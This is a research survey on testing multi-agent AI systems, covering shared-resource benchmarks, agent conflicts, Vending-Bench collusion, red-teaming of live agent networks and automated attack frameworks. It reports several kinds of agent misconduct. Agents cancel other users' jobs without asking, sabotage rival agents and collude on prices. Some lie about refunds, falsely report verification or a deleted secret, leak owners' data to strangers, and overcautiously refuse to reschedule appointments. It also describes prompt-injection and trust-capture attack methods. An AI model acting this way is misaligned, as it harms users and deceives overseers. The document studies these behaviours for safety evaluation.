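The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents whose users want different things from a shared resource. It compared a coordinator that receives every user's request with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In some teams, the agents could message each other. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. The researchers plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

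In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. Each researcher asks an agent to complete a list of jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The researchers mention deadlines and consequences but give no explicit priorities, so the agents must work out which jobs matter most. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of what the best possible plan would achieve. With Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, teams with messages 30% and teams without messages 7%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

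Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an evaluator who looks only at the group's total score could prefer agents that override other users' jobs.

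In the second environment, four users each want a correction merged into a shared codebase before a deadline, but there is time to merge only some of the corrections. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator.

The third environment is a fully booked clinic. To see an urgent patient in time, an agent has to move a routine patient's appointment to another time and tell that patient. The facts that make the case urgent arrive in a single call in half the scenarios, and are scattered over two to five calls, which may reach different agents, in the other half. With GPT-5.6-sol, one of two GPT-5.6 versions in the study, the team succeeded in 92.8% of cases when the facts arrived in one call and 56.9% when they were scattered. The coordinator succeeded in 96.8% and 92.6%, respectively.

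Opus 5's problem was different. Its team trailed the coordinator by 12 points even when each patient's facts came in one call. In 80% of the cases where facts were scattered and a patient missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), though they could still read shared patient notes. Many agents were unwilling to move a routine appointment and offered a later day instead. When agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the team's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without these instructions.

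In the last environment, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator's final order met the request about twice as often as the team's. The user's agent almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order (94–99% of runs). But messages arrived with a delay, and the ordering agent had received the request before it placed the order in only 47–67% of runs. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of the reruns with the rule met the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without it.

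The coordinator in these experiments makes all the decisions and sees all the requests, so the gap measures the combined effect of losing both advantages. The comparison shows how much worse separate agents do, but it doesn't show that anyone could avoid the loss, because users who don't know or trust each other may have no coordinator to turn to. Paliskara and colleagues scored outcomes mechanically from the logs. However, they used language models to write the scenarios and to judge whether agents had consented to takeovers, and they did not check those judgements against human ones.

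### Pooling work and information

Groups sometimes do better than single agents, or at least find different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the group condition, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. For comparison, independent agents each searched a part of the code that the researchers assigned. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

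The group also used about four times as many tokens as the independent agents, 27 million against 6.5 million. It still found more flaws per million tokens, 9.9 against 3.2. But about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and the researchers had confined the independent agents to that code. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Much of the difference therefore came from the group's greater computing and its freedom to search outside the core code. The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but only 12 were found by both, so the group missed 9 that the independent agents found.

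Groups did much worse when they had to combine what their members knew. In a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists also use with people, four agents discuss two options, such as job candidates, and then vote for one. The facts that all four share favour the wrong option, but facts known only to individual members show that the other is better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Over 400 runs per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85%, while groups running on the other models did so in 17–36%. These other groups did worse than chance (50%) because they followed the misleading facts their members shared.

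The solo agent didn't have to get facts from anyone else, so this comparison, like the one with the coordinator, measures how much performance drops when information is spread out. That drop still matters to a company that gives several agents access to different files.

Agents on the same model can also interfere with each other by behaving too similarly. When Anthropic brought 30 agents online at the same time to build a game, 18 of them independently gave their first branch of the code the same name. In a more harmful case, agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic gives these as examples and does not say how often they happened. It expects agents in real deployments to vary more because they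 will have different histories and run on different models.

### Conflicting instructions on one machine

Agents can also come into conflict even when nobody tells them to compete. Anthropic placed three copies of a model on separate computers and asked each to translate the same program on a fourth computer into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each model had 120 runs of four hours each.

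Agents on every model tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a resolution.

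The 98% figure covers how the conflicts ended, not how the agents behaved during them. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked out the others and later undid the lockout. In several, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The agent working in Rust reasoned about how to propose measures that looked neutral but would favour Rust. An evaluator would have to decide whether such a truce counts as success, since two of the three users did not get what they asked for and none had agreed to the contest.

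This experiment compares models with one another. It has no single-agent condition, because a lone agent would have had nobody to fight.

### Rival sellers

Anthropic also put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. All sold the same product and had the same wholesale cost, and each was instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched prices to the penny without a direct channel, by using a public list.

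The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because competition would also push identical sellers to the same price, close to wholesale cost. Anthropic describes the matching prices as collusion but does not say how far above cost they were.

The best-known test of competing agents is Vending-Bench Arena, by the company Andon Labs. It extends a single-agent benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and deals with suppliers, some of them dishonest. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. The technology site Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there.

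Andon Labs later saw Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fix prices, lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed such behaviour to training for running businesses and training for resisting hostile agents, and left both out of Opus 4.8. He writes that the behaviours then disappeared.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and showed none of the other behaviours. In one case it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing with rivals to do so. It was often aware of being in a simulation, and when it declined to collude, it tended to cite fear of a penalty. Its restraint might therefore not carry over to a setting where it expects no penalty.

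Opus 4.8 was also easier to exploit. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In the Arena it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model likewise describes it as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against instructions hidden in material it reads.

Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways besides the omitted training, so we can't conclude that the omitted training made the models both tougher and less honest. Andon Labs found that at its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 filled its working memory faster and had to condense it more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in whether they received the extra training.

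The improvement in honesty did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned, and that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5 went further in some respects. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces with other sellers, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, and it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

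### What could a better single-agent test have predicted?

The same model often did well alone, so testing one agent on the whole job would have misled the operators of many of these groups. A better single-agent test would put the agent in the position it will have in the group, with prepared messages and files in place of the other agents. Anthropic ran one such test, in which an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could notice contradictions. As the scout lied more, Mythos 5 stayed at around 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

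A scripted test could have predicted much of what went wrong in the clinic. With one urgent caller and a full calendar, it would show that an agent offers a later day rather than moving a routine appointment. Invented supplier quotes and unpaid refunds can also occur without a rival, because they involve only a supplier and a customer, which the single-agent Vending-Bench can simulate.

For the sepsis teams, a tester could give one agent a small part of a program that misses most patients, and see whether it runs the whole program and tries to fix it. Predicting the team's behavior from that result requires an assumption about how the agents' decisions are related. Suppose each coding agent has a 10% chance of running the whole program. If the eight agents decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If copies of the same model all decide alike, it stays at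 10%. A tester cannot distinguish these cases by testing one agent unless they repeat the test in all eight positions and know how the manager would divide the work.

Scripts are less useful when agents keep reacting to one another. A scripted rival can test whether an agent accepts a price agreement, but it can't show where prices settle when every seller is adjusting to the others. An agent using the job system alone would have had little reason to request access 30 times a second. In the conflict over the programming language, a script could provoke the first act of sabotage, but a truce requires all three agents to agree. Anthropic's runs used three copies of one model, so even the 98% figure is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave when sharing a machine with a less conciliatory model.

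The tester also has to know what to put in the script. Paliskara and colleagues learned from their group runs that agents were placing orders before the relevant message had reached them. A tester can now check a single agent for the same fault by delaying a message on purpose. That would take far fewer tokens than running the group again, since one pass through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

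## What does red-teaming a live network of agents find?

Scripted tests only cover failures that someone has already thought of. To find others, red-teamers can attack a live network, whose agents have stored notes about their past dealings with one another, and see what fails.

### How it differs from attacking a chatbot

An attack on a chatbot succeeds if a reply contains something the developer prohibits, such as instructions for making a weapon. The tester then resets the chatbot by opening a new conversation.

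In a network, an attacker can target the agents' stored notes, the channels between them, and any reputation scores that affect which agents the others believe. The attacker is usually an ordinary participant who controls one or a few accounts. They may never contact the person they want to harm, because other agents can pass the attack along.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded in a network. An agent may write a polite refusal after it has already sent the requested file. Testers therefore check whether private data reached the attacker, how many agents took part, how long the effect lasted, who paid for it, and whether anyone could have traced the attack. The network may not return to its starting state afterwards, because the agents may remember the attack.

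### Microsoft's attacks on over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal Microsoft platform isolated from the outside world. More than 100 agents were active on it, each acting for a human user and running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a public forum, sent each other direct messages, arranged meetings, exchanged currency and traded goods. By the time the tests began, they had weeks of conversation history and established relationships and reputations.

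The platform had some basic protections. Agents voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could use their tools only a limited number of times.

The researchers found four kinds of risk. The first is *propagation*, in which an attack passes from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. They sent one message to one agent in a test group of six. Each agent revealed private data from its user's wallet, chose another agent and passed the message on. After six steps the message returned to the first agent, and it went on circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limit. By then it had caused over 100 calls to language models, all billed to the agents' users. The calls also used up the agents' tool budgets, which may have kept them from doing other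 work.

Each agent passed the message to one other agent, so this was a single chain rather than the branching outbreak calculated earlier, and one refusal would have ended it. If each agent had a 60% chance of complying, all six would have complied only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047), so these agents were probably more compliant than that. Still, this is one chain through six of the platform's agents, and Microsoft Research gives no overall success rate for this or any other attack.

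In *amplification*, an attacker uses an agent's good reputation to introduce a false claim, which other agents then build up. In the test, the attacker got one agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour on the forum, and nudged a few more to support the accusation. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Others invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes for it.

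The voting system was one of the platform's protections, but it made the false claim more visible. The attacker never posted anything, so nothing on the forum linked them to the claim. The user whose agent made the accusation had neither written nor approved it.

In the tests of *trust capture*, the attacker took over the way agents check each other's claims by controlling three accounts that vouched for one another. An agent that asked around for confirmation got it from the attacker. Many agents complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and gave summaries, times and message counts for each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, where it could affect everything the agent did afterwards. A third reported that it had already verified the request, although the logs contained no sign of this. Some agents refused because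 they did not accept agreement between accounts as proof.

*Invisibility* means that no single agent can see where an attack came from. In one attack, the target agent held sensitive details about its user, including a medical schedule and a disability accommodation. The attacker sent one message to a different agent, which wrote its own friendly request to the target, obtained the details over five messages and passed them back. The conversation contained no trace of the attacker after the first step. The attack harmed both agents' users, since one lost control of their medical data and the other's agent worked for a stranger. Only someone who could follow messages across the whole network would have seen the attack.

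Microsoft Research writes that testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce any of these attacks. This is convincing for the false accusation, where dozens of agents were reacting to each other's comments and votes, but less so for the other attacks. Single-agent tests with a stored message or a scripted stranger would expose the weakness in each agent, but not the twelve-minute loop or the bill. Since the researchers report no comparison with single agents, the exercise does not show how much of the harm depended on the network.

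The results may also depend on which models the agents run on. In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found that smaller models such as GPT-4o were highly vulnerable to instructions that an attacker had planted in what they read, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Some agents in the network exercise also ran on GPT-4o, but the results are not broken down by model. A network of late-2026 models might resist attacks better.

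### Resistance that spread

The attacks also led some agents to develop defenses that spread through the network. One agent, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting its user's private data, began to post warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later refused attacks that had previously succeeded, echoing the manifesto's language. New agents adopted the same norms before anyone had attacked them.

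The echoed language is good evidence that the manifesto had some influence. But only a few agents started to behave this way on their own, and Microsoft Research does not report how far the success rate fell. The norms also spread through the same forum and votes as the false accusation, so agents that take good advice from a popular post might also take bad advice.

The results of a live exercise depend on the order of the attacks, because each attack can change how the agents respond to the next. An attack that fails in the third week might have succeeded in the first, before the agents had discussed anything like it.

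Microsoft Research recommends that platforms limit how often and how fast agents can pass a message on, quarantine suspected outbreaks, check whether apparent witnesses are independent, and record which agent told what to whom. The exercise offers direct evidence only for the limits, since a cap on actions finally stopped the circulating message.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had run a smaller, more open-ended exercise in February, described in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six personal agents with OpenClaw, each running around the clock on a separate virtual machine. Each agent had memory files, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a shell (a text interface for running commands). The agents could use their tools without restriction and even rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord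 server, while two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper describes eleven main cases. Something went wrong in ten of them, and in the other, one agent taught another to download research papers. The paper also describes five attacks that the researchers count as failed.

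In most of the ten failures, a person attacked one agent. One agent refused to tell a stranger the social security number in its owner's email, but then supplied the full text of the email, including the number. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Separately, that same agent deleted its own email setup to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had asked it to keep. It announced that the secret was gone, but the email containing it was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. These failures depend on memory, tools and competing demands from several people, but not on a second agent.

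In other cases, agents did affect each other. The researchers tested whether two agents would get stuck in an endless conversation, and in one attempt the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, but nothing in the setup would have ended it. One of the agents also set up a permanent background job to check for new messages from the other.

That test grew out of a false alarm. An owner saw agents replying to each other without pause, panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even the people running a live network with many participants can mistake the cause of what they see.

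In a more serious case, an agent adopted a set of rules from a document that an outsider could still edit. When the outsider later changed the rules, the agent followed them, removing people from the Discord server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being told to. This resembles the propagation that Microsoft later observed, except that the agent passed on a link whose contents the outsider could change at any time.

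Some agents protected each other. A researcher made the same request to both Claude agents, and one refused while the other complied. The two agents then discussed the request without being instructed to. The one that had refused warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the other agreed to be more careful.

In another apparent success, both Claude agents correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. But they checked the claim by asking that same Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same answer. They then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation, although both relied on the same check. The agents that fell for Microsoft's three false witnesses made a similar mistake when they trusted several sources without asking whether those sources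 were independent.

*Agents of Chaos* has less evidence than the Microsoft exercise about what agents do when left alone, because people started most of the agents' actions and the timers meant to wake the agents often failed.

### What one successful attack proves

Shapira and colleagues report cases instead of failure rates because they wanted to establish that critical weaknesses exist under realistic conditions. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a lot of evidence. Open-ended attacks can also find problems that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark. The researchers were testing an early prototype, and they do not claim that its failures are beyond repair.

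One successful attack shows that these agents, set up in this way, can give a stranger their owner's email. The owner can act on that without knowing how often it happens, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

The frequency remains unknown. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

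1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time, and if the chance is 1%, 300 attempts will produce at least one 95% of the time. A reader who hears only about the success cannot tell these two systems apart. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one found a way. The paper does not document all the unsuccessful attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

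An attack's success rate matters more for checking whether a fix worked than for deciding whether to fix the vulnerability. If an attack used to succeed half the time, a single failure after the fix is very weak evidence that the fix worked. The rate also matters more when choosing between two designs, since a determined team will probably find some successful attack on each. Accidents have no attacker who keeps trying, so their frequency largely determines how much harm to expect.

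### Attackers that learn from each attempt

Estimating a rate takes many attempts, and people make them slowly. In automated red-teaming, a language model proposes an attack, software runs it against the target, and a judge scores the outcome. The attacking model then uses the score to improve its next attempt. This is a form of dynamic testing, and systems differ mainly in what the attacker may change.

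The attacker in *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) changes the situation the agents face. The simulated society has 100 agents of eight types, such as finance, health and science. In each round, the software picks one or several agents at random, and the attacker writes a scenario for them to complete, together or in competition. A coordinating model decides whose turn it is and assigns each agent beliefs and emotions. Model judges then score every agent from −2 (seriously harmful) to 2 (very helpful), and the worst score counts. The attacker receives the scores and a summary of each agent's weaknesses before it writes more scenarios.

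Each experiment ran for 100 rounds. With DeepSeek R1 as the attacker, at least one agent behaved unsafely in 7–11% of scenarios when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 87–96% when they ran on a model from Mistral. These models are now very old. The more important finding here is that, in every experiment, scenarios with several agents exposed unsafe behaviour more often than those with one agent.

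Having more agents in a scenario could produce that result even if interaction has no effect, because a scenario counts as unsafe if any agent in it is unsafe. One of the researchers checked a sample of 50 scenarios by hand, and it contained 156 agents, or about three per scenario. If each agent is unsafe 10% of the time and none of them influences the others, a scenario with three agents is unsafe about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). To show that interaction makes agents less safe, the researchers would have to compare the rate per agent in the two kinds of scenario.

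Three more recent systems test one agent at a time and change its environment. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated copies of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The attacker can plant harmful content in the user's request, a tool's description, a packaged set of instructions called a skill, ordinary material such as emails, or a combination of these.

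The judge in DTap is a program that checks the final state of the simulated services, for example whether money has left an account. This is more reliable than reading the agent's replies, because agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues let the attacker refine each attack for up to ten rounds against one stand-in agent. They then selected high-quality, successful attacks and replayed them unchanged on the other agents. The attacker therefore adapts only while the benchmark is being built, and other developers receive a static evaluation. When a third party planted the harmful content and the user's request was innocent, attack success rates ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's kit with Gemini 3 Pro.

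The surrounding software clearly affected how often these attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the success rate was 46.7% in OpenAI's kit and 35.6% in OpenClaw, a difference that a safety test of the model alone could not have shown.

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against an attacker that adapts during the test. As the agent works, the attacker can alter files, tools, connections to outside services, and the agent's plan and memory, but the agent's task and the safety rules stay the same. There are 10,513 scenarios, and completing one takes a median of 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in DTap. An attack counts only if both a program and a model judge confirm it.

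Across 75 combinations of 15 agents and five models, attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time. The success rate ranged from 59.2% against Claude Opus 4.8, the most resistant model, to 94.7% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the least resistant. Attacks that changed the whole environment succeeded more often than those that changed only the agent's instructions, by about 2 percentage points in the simplest scenarios and 17 in the most complex ones.

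The attacker in these tests has a lot of power. It can try repeatedly, and it can edit an agent's plan, which few real attackers could do. But attacks that changed only the files in the agent's workspace still succeeded 92.5% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The most relevant result for continually running agents is that the median agent took 37 further actions between first reading something the attacker had changed and doing something unsafe. A short test would stop before the damage appeared. In some cases, the agent had checked some content and found it risky, but did not check again when equivalent content turned up later in a place it trusted. In others, the agent's plan stayed the same while the file the plan referred to changed.

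In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026) look for harm that comes from combining services. Their target is a personal agent in a simulated ecosystem of 30 services with 914 tools. The user's request is always harmless, and the researchers vary the sequence of tools that the agent will need.

The number of possible sequences is enormous, so the attacker first maps how the tools connect. For each tool, it lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it could do. It draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. For instance, an arrow runs from a tool that creates documents to one that shares them. The map contains 29,367 of about 835,000 possible arrows. The attacker then starts from a tool that could cause a certain harm, follows the arrows backwards at random, and writes a scenario around the path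 it finds. If the scenario leads to harm, the attacker swaps in other tools to look for variants. If the agent gets stuck, the attacker repairs the step that blocked it.

The main score is the share of generated scenarios that two model judges both classify as ending in harm. Across 250 scenarios for each of four models, the average was 19.2%, compared with 10.5% and 2.7% for two earlier methods. The search was also broader, with agents using 41.5% of the available tools, compared with 13.9% and 23.7% under the earlier methods. But Jung and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the result depends heavily on the judges. Counting a scenario as harmful when *either* judge flagged it would raise the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

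X-AgentRed addresses a problem similar to that of the two agents that leaked customer files through a shared folder, but in Jung and colleagues' tests one agent performs all the steps. A tester could probably use the same kind of map for a network by dividing the tools among several agents, although the paper does not include such a test.

The headline figures of the four systems measure different things:

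| System | Agents in one test | Headline figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscopic teaming | One or several | 7–96%, depending on model and attacker | Scenarios in which at least one agent was unsafe |
| DTap | One | 17.7–55.7%, depending on agent and model | Selected attacks by a third party that worked when replayed |
| OpenART | One | 85.0% | Attacks that succeeded after adapting to the agent |
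| X-AgentRed | One | 19.2% | Newly written scenarios that ended in harm |

Claude Opus 4.8's figure is 59.2% in OpenART and 7.6% in X-AgentRed, a gap that reflects the tests more than the model. Such percentages are useful for comparing agents within one test, but they don't predict how often a deployed agent will fail, because an attacking model doesn't generate events in the proportions that occur in real use.

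Live exercises and automated systems have so far covered different parts of the problem. Microsoft's live exercise used agents with weeks of shared history but produced no success rates. Automated systems do produce success rates, but Kaleidoscopic Teaming is the only one whose agents react to one another, and it stops each scenario after ten interactions. To measure how often a false accusation spreads on a platform like Microsoft's, a tester would have to save the whole network, including every agent's memory, and restore it before each attempt. DTap already does this for its simulated services. Microsoft Research calls for controlled benchmarks to measure the risks it found and the effect of its proposed defences.

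## Why does a test result go out of date while agents keep running, and what can replace the one-off test?

A saved copy of a network lets testers repeat an attack, but the live network keeps changing. Its agents store new notes, operators add tools and replace models, other agents arrive and leave, and everyone who deals with the agents adjusts to them. Any of these changes can make a test result out of date, and they call for different remedies.

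### Changes inside the agent

The effect of memory is hard to isolate in ordinary records. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, covering the 20 months to August 2001. Violations such as leaks of private information mounted over time, but they also mounted for an agent without memory, because Enron was nearing collapse and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

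To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent on the same 40 requests with each saved copy, without letting it store anything from the test. They also ran each request with no memory at all. They counted a violation only if the run with memory was unsafe, the run without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory.

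In simulated medical and university offices, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that search widely through the agent's history, even though all the stored material came from harmless everyday work. The rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a system that favours recent items. The researchers deliberately included requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these figures don't show how often a deployed agent would fail.

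Al-Tawaha and colleagues then planted fake passwords in the files of agents running on OpenClaw and a similar platform. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes made the agents more likely to expose the passwords in all seven combinations of model and platform. A single-agent test finds this effect if the agent's memory is well filled, but would miss it if the agent were newly installed.

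New software can change what an agent can do while the model stays the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains". They come from more computing power during use, better tools and scaffolds, or restricted assets such as classified data. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer's report that a model can't do something therefore applies only to the software and computing power available at the time of the test.

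Critics can reply that the underlying model still limits what better software can achieve, and many of the best-known demonstrations did use leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that models still need testing, but they worry that cheap software improvements let more people reach a dangerous capability, even if the strongest systems stay ahead. They suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and code sites for new techniques and retest models already on the market with them.

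Learning during use would change a system more, because it alters the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. CodeBot might learn to exploit security flaws from conversations with researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might refuse less often, because most users who object to a refusal turn out to be legitimate. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

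An operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what the model has learned, limiting how far it may drift from its tested state, and retesting it automatically if it exceeds those limits. The essay reports no experiments, and in January 2026 it described large-scale learning of this kind as still some way off for leading models. But developers already replace models in steps, as OpenAI did when it moved its mathematics agents to a further-trained model partway through their work. Retesting at each replacement covers that case, provided the operator knows the model has been replaced.

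### An environment that adapts to the agent

Even an agent that never changes could do worse as its surroundings change. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of others. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete there for scarce slots, agents have to respond faster, and rivals have changed their strategies.

Some of this would have happened anyway, but deploying the agent can cause part of it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the mathematics for that part. It covers predictions that influence what they predict. If a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely.

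Let θ be the deployed system, Z a situation it meets, and ℓ(Z; θ) the loss it incurs there. D(θ) is the probability distribution of situations once θ is in use. The expected loss in deployment, or performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A tester who tries out a new system θ′ in conditions shaped by the old system θ estimates something else, the decoupled performative risk:

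DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The gap between PR(θ′) and DPR(θ, θ′) remains however many test cases the tester runs.

Suppose a restaurant app releases 20 tables at noon, and every agent that asks for one has an equal chance. A firm tests one new agent against 5 others, so the new agent always gets a table. The firm then deploys 100 copies. Now 105 agents compete for 20 tables, and each fails with probability 85/105, or about 81%, although no copy has changed since the test.

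A single copy would face the same odds if 99 agents from other firms joined the market. Perdomo and colleagues leave out such turnover because they assume that deploying the same system always produces the same conditions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines the response D(θ) with an outside change P_t, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set their relative strength at time t. The distinction matters because the firm can limit how many copies it runs but not how many agents other firms run.

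The firm could keep testing and adjusting until the results settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the loss function is well behaved and the environment responds weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise it may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a suboptimal model stays in use while the developer tries to catch up with the change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches a stable point regardless of how the environment responds.

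A stable point is not necessarily a good one. In a simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ when a model predicts 0.5 + θ. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. If the model first predicts 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If the developer refits the model after each round, it predicts 70%, then 75%, then 76.25%, and approaches 76.7%, where the prediction equals the actual probability of heads. But a model that always predicted 90% would have a lower average squared error (0.170 against 0.179), because it would raise the probability of heads to 80% and so make the coin more predictable.

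An agent that passes every retest may likewise be well suited to conditions that it helped create and that are bad for people, such as a market where all sellers' agents have settled on high prices. The theorems themselves are harder to apply to networks of agents, because most of the theorems assume an environment that responds the same way every time.

### How long does a result stay useful?

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, measured this for Zara, a deployed agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. The researchers compared the scores with a log of changes to the agent's software.

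They treat reliability as a quantity that moves unpredictably between tests. If its variance grows by q each week, and P is the variance left after the last test, then the uncertainty reaches the size of a change D after

s = (D² − P) / q weeks.

For D they used 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around a software release. The weekly movement that the log did not explain had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q is about 0.086², or 0.0074, and P was about 0.003. This gives (0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as D had happened.

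Five weeks is a rough figure for one agent, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement came from a single jump in late May, and Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether an unlogged change, an unannounced update by the model's supplier or a different mix of applicants caused it. Zara also talks to people one at a time. In a network, the other agents also cause movement, which could shorten the period.

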